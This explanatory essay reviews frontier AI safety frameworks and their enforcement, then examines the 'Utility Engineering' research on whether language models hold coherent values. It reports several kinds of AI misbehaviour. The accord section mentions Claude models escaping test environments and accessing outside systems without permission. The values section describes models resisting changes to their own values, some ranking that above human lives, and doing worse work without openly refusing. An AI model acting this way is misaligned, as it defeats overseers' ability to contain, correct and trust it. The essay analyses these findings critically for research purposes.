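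The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) pointed out that Deep Research gave the public its first access to the full version of o3, anticipating a possible reply from OpenAI that it was a new product and not a new model. OpenAI had published the system card by 6 March, when CAIS sent out No. 49. This safety report was therefore up to a month late, and "appears to violate" was about right. The passage that CAIS quoted sets no deadline, but a safety report is much less useful once customers have been using the system for weeks.

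According to METR, OpenAI reported that versions of models like Deep Research, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which put them close to the High threshold. The first subscribers could not have learned this from a system card because OpenAI had not yet published one.

### Promises that their authors can rewrite

The main argument for voluntary frameworks is that they turn a vague intention into something outsiders can check. The Midas Project could grade sixteen companies only because the companies had promised a specific document by a set date. CAIS could complain about Deep Research for much the same reason. A voluntary system also lets companies try different methods before legislatures write one into law.

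However, it is harder to check whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve frameworks, finds the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would still get only a little over half the available points, about three times the median score. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a status report on the leading developers, found that two of the five large Western companies had substantially put their frameworks into practice and one was still working on it. The institute could not tell for the other two. The two positive findings relied on the companies' own survey answers.

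The stronger objection is that a company can change its promise when it becomes inconvenient. Some frameworks had conditions from the beginning. Meta promised certain protections against theft only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google said that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. This is reasonable, since one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards. But the Seoul commitments contain no such condition, and a company that follows this rule may end up only as careful as its least careful rival.

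OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework within three months of rating a model on it. When it released o3-mini in January 2025, it rated the model "Medium" for persuasion and autonomy, among other risks. The second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025 in Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's list, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. There may be good reasons to handle persuasion elsewhere.

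Anthropic has revised its policy far more often. Version 2.0 was in force during the Paris summit, and METR's *Published company policies* lists seven new versions since then, up to 3.4. Frequent revision is not a bad sign in itself, because the science is changing quickly and a policy from 2023 would now be badly out of date. The Future of Life Institute still considers Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and credits the company with committing to outside audits, but urges it to reverse changes it made in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

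These cases partly support both sides. METR keeps old versions of Anthropic's policy online, so anyone can see what the company changed and criticise it, which would be impossible if the policy were private. But public criticism is the only penalty, since the Seoul commitments ask a company that changes its approach to give its reasons, and nobody has the power to reject those reasons.

### From promises to law

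California has since removed part of this freedom. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The last duty matters most, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. Anthropic first published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, presumably to keep its legal duties apart from its voluntary policy. Developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they release a new frontier model. A gap like the one with Deep Research would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Companies still choose their own thresholds, though, so the law does more to make them keep their commitments than to strengthen those commitments.

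European rules are more specific about what a framework must contain. Companies may sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet the binding requirements of the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

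Both sets of rules cover thresholds, safeguards and some account of outside testing, which make up much of what companies had promised in Seoul. The best result of the voluntary frameworks is probably that legislators could require what several companies had already said was possible.

The federal government has continued to rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CAIS had barely mentioned the Paris summit, but it made the accord the lead story of *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

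*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and a committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The companies should also make sure their models do not break into other systems. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

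The accord is stronger on outside checks than the Seoul commitments, which asked companies only to explain how outsiders were involved, if at all. It is weaker on withholding models, since none of its four layers sets a threshold at which a company must do so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

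The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would each form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

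## Do language models have values of their own, as the Utility Engineering paper says?

Large language models have values of their own in a limited sense, because they answer questions about their preferences so consistently that one ranking can predict most of the answers. However, the paper's most striking numbers, including a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, depend a good deal on how researchers ask the questions. The evidence that these preferences affect what models do outside a survey is also mixed.

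"Utility Engineering" was the lead story of No. 48. The researchers, most of them at CAIS, wanted to know whether models only repeat opinions from their training text or have a system of values that shapes their decisions.

### How the survey worked

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some would change the world (an asteroid strike), and some are about AI (a group of AIs becomes citizens of Japan). The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times in each order, in case the model favoured one position. They surveyed 23 models this way, 18 of them open-weight. In this research, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks it more often than the alternative,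 with no implication that the model has feelings.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked about 8,965 of these, concentrating on pairs that looked close, according to the version of their paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. They then fitted a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

Real answers are noisy, so the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then:

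P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the probability is Φ(0.8), or about 79%. It would be 50% if the means were equal.

Numbers can be fitted to any set of answers, so the researchers tested whether theirs also predicted answers they had not used in the fit. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the numbers predicted 92% of these answers correctly. The same kind of function fitted to random answers predicted 50.3% correctly, about the same as guessing.

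### What the researchers found

If a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, its preferences form a cycle and no utility function can describe them. Mazeika and colleagues report that the chance of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. The NeurIPS version gives a figure for GPT-4o that works out at about 2.5%, still well below the figure of about a third for random answers.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The more capable models also agreed with one another more, even when different companies had built them. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. That makes it harder to call the values a model's "own", since the shared ranking may largely reflect what people write online. They answer that preferences this structured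 can guide decisions wherever they came from.

Several experiments looked for signs that models have values of their own. More capable models gave a gamble a utility close to the average utility of its possible results, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. In the larger models, the researchers could also predict utilities from activity inside the network. They also asked open questions, such as which painting in Boston's Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

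Two of the findings bear on whether people could keep control of such systems. When the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, more capable models gave lower utilities to the bigger reversals. They were therefore less accepting of changes to their values. The researchers add that this does not show present models actively resisting such changes. On the other hand, more capable models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI power through force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Models' attraction to other kinds of power was moderate and did not grow with capability.

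### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known kind of result in the paper is an exchange rate: how much of one good has the same fitted utility as a given amount of another. The researchers asked about different quantities of each good, such as the number of people from a country whom someone saves from terminal illness. They then fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the quantity, and a and b are constants for that good. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. To find an exchange rate, set the utilities of two goods equal:

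a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂

If the two curves have the same slope a, this simplifies to N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same fitted utility as one Japanese life. By the same method, roughly ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

The exponential makes these ratios sensitive to small changes in the curves. With a slope of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, a gap of 1.15 between the two curves gives an exchange rate of ten to one, and a gap of 0.35 gives two to one. If a model assigns barely more utility to saving 100 people than to saving 10, the slope is small, and a slight preference between countries becomes a very large exchange rate.

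"Utility Engineering" says that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. Olli Järviniemi, an early critic, thought this went much too far. From that wording, a reader might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a war, to weight charities in the same proportion, or to tolerate ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees. Researchers could test all of these in simulations, but a survey provides very little evidence about them. The authors' side replied that if someone says they hate people from a certain country, most of us would worry even if that person hadn't hurt anybody. That is a good reason to study GPT-4o's answers, but it doesn't justify the word "willing", because nothing was at stake in the survey.

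### Changing the preferences, and what No. 48 left out

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to match the choices of a simulated citizen assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected members of the public meet and deliberate. In the simulation, a larger Llama model played six Americans for each question, and each of them voted. The researchers took their ages, jobs and incomes from census data and assigned each a party at random. On questions outside the training set, the small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

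Ordinary training can change a model's survey answers fairly easily. It is less clear whether it changes anything deeper, partly because the test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions. The researchers also report that political bias visibly fell, but they told the simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and the simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. This difference alone could have pushed the votes to the right, so it is difficult to say how much the census profiles contributed to the drop.

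In No. 48, the Center for AI Safety called the assembly "a representative group of individuals" and did not mention that a language model had played every member. Most readers would have pictured real people. The Center also left out the models' growing aversion to coercive power, which is probably the most reassuring result in the paper. But it left out the finding on value change too, so it was not simply choosing the frightening parts.

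CAIS told newsletter readers that the results challenge the view that AI outputs merely reflect biases in the training data. "Utility Engineering" does argue this, but it also gives shared training data as the likely reason that models' preferences converge. CAIS left this out, which made the values sound more independent of human writing than the researchers had shown.

### How consistent are the answers?

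One early objection was that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than their content did. The researchers responded with an appendix arguing that models choose by position when they are indifferent between the options. When offered a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in either order. It always took the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

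If a model always picks option A, whichever outcome is listed there, averaging its answers over the two orders gives an even split. Across many models, utility functions fitted after this averaging predicted the answers markedly better than those fitted without it. This reply is convincing, because a person who doesn't care which of two boxes to tick may always tick the first one and still have firm opinions about other questions.

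The researchers also asked the questions in seven languages, with spelling mistakes, with different option labels and phrasings, and after long records of programming work. The utilities for GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, stayed highly correlated across these variations.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. They point out that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is fairly easy, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B. They built 100 "ladders" from Mazeika's outcomes, each with seven versions of one statement from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it picked each better version at least as often as every worse one.

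GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of these comparisons when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% and 74.3%. The smaller model was therefore the more coherent of the two, which does not fit the trend in "Utility Engineering".

The test is so strict that its scores make the models look worse than they are. If a model picks one version 50% of the time and the next version up 48% of the time, the whole comparison fails, even if every other step goes in the right direction. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is strict and use others alongside it. Their results still count against the stronger claim of a coherent value system. The broad claim that stated preferences are coherent has held up, but a single ranking describes large differences between outcomes much better than fine ones.

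### The numbers move with the question

The exchange rates have held up less well. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran some of the experiments with the researchers' code and found the original question ambiguous. It offers a choice between, say, saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, but doesn't specify what happens to the people in the other option. A model could therefore answer by picking the better of two pieces of news.

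nostalgebraist therefore rewrote the options to spell out that one group would live and the other would die. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The rates were still not exactly one to one. If the original numbers had measured a fixed value for each life, this clarification should have made little difference.

The claim about selfishness may have a similar problem. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, nostalgebraist found that the model valued extra years of healthy life for "you" much more when the prompt didn't specify that "you" meant an AI assistant. Without that note, the model may not have taken "you" to mean an AI. The test did not include GPT-4o, the model behind the published claim.

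Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately asked about states of the world. Changing the consequences in a question changes the states it describes, he said, so some change in the utilities was to be expected. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether choosing one group meant losing the other. More importantly, he conceded that the models do not have a single utility function, and that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. The ten-to-one figure is therefore best read as describing how GPT-4o answered one particular question without reasoning first.

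In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, writing that the questions do not set a common starting point, so each model can assume its own. For example, a model that believed cancer had already been cured might place little value on news of a cure. They report seeing little distortion from this in practice.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test. Five models chose between outcomes from a set of 50, both with no other task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason briefly before choosing. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings), which supports the original paper on the broad ordering. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts,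 and the rankings of human lives and self-preservation were among the less stable.

Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's fitted utility by another's, after setting the utility of "no change" to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. These are ratios of utilities, not of numbers of lives, so we can't use them to work out how much the ten-to-one figure would change across contexts. They do show that the strength of a preference depends on what the model is doing at the time.

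Their most worrying example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested only one context could have missed the problem, as with the Reddit version, or thought it was general, as with the school essay.

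These results are compatible with the stability Mazeika's team found, because a new task is a bigger change than new wording. In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B which of two countries was better on traits such as "vibes" and culture. Changing the context shifted the answers significantly in 37% of their tests, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. They did not establish whether the context changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read.

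### From answers to behaviour

The paper's most important claim for safety is that the preferences drive behaviour. Mazeika's team offered the free-form questions as evidence, but choosing a painting to save from an imaginary fire is still a survey answer. Mazeika replied that for a language model, saying is effectively doing. This is partly right, since people act on what models tell them. But a model can probably distinguish a question about a museum fire from a real emergency, and it may act differently in the emergency.

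Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the survey on seven models and got similarly consistent answers, with fitted utilities that predicted about 94% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the promise.

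The judges chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They should have chosen it more often if the preferences worked as incentives. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than no incentive.

The null result is meaningful because Zhou and Ackerman showed that the models could produce better writing and the judges could recognise it. When the prompt said that the competition was important and the model should do its best, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

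The stakes mattered in one case, when winning would fund something harmful. The models then did worse work, and the judges chose it only 40.5% of the time over work done when no outcome was offered. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this looks more like the effect of safety training than of a hidden ranking of nationalities. Still, it shows that a model can lower the quality of its work without openly refusing.

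Effort is only one kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman describe another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their patterns of refusal but had mixed or no effect on task performance. The two studies are consistent if preferences influence what a model recommends without increasing its effort. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they acknowledge that results could differ for later models or in other settings.

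The evidence so far gives more reason to check models' advice than to fear that they are secretly working towards outcomes they prefer. A model that ranks lives by nationality could give biased advice about foreign aid, even if it would not write a better essay when promised that doing so would save those lives.
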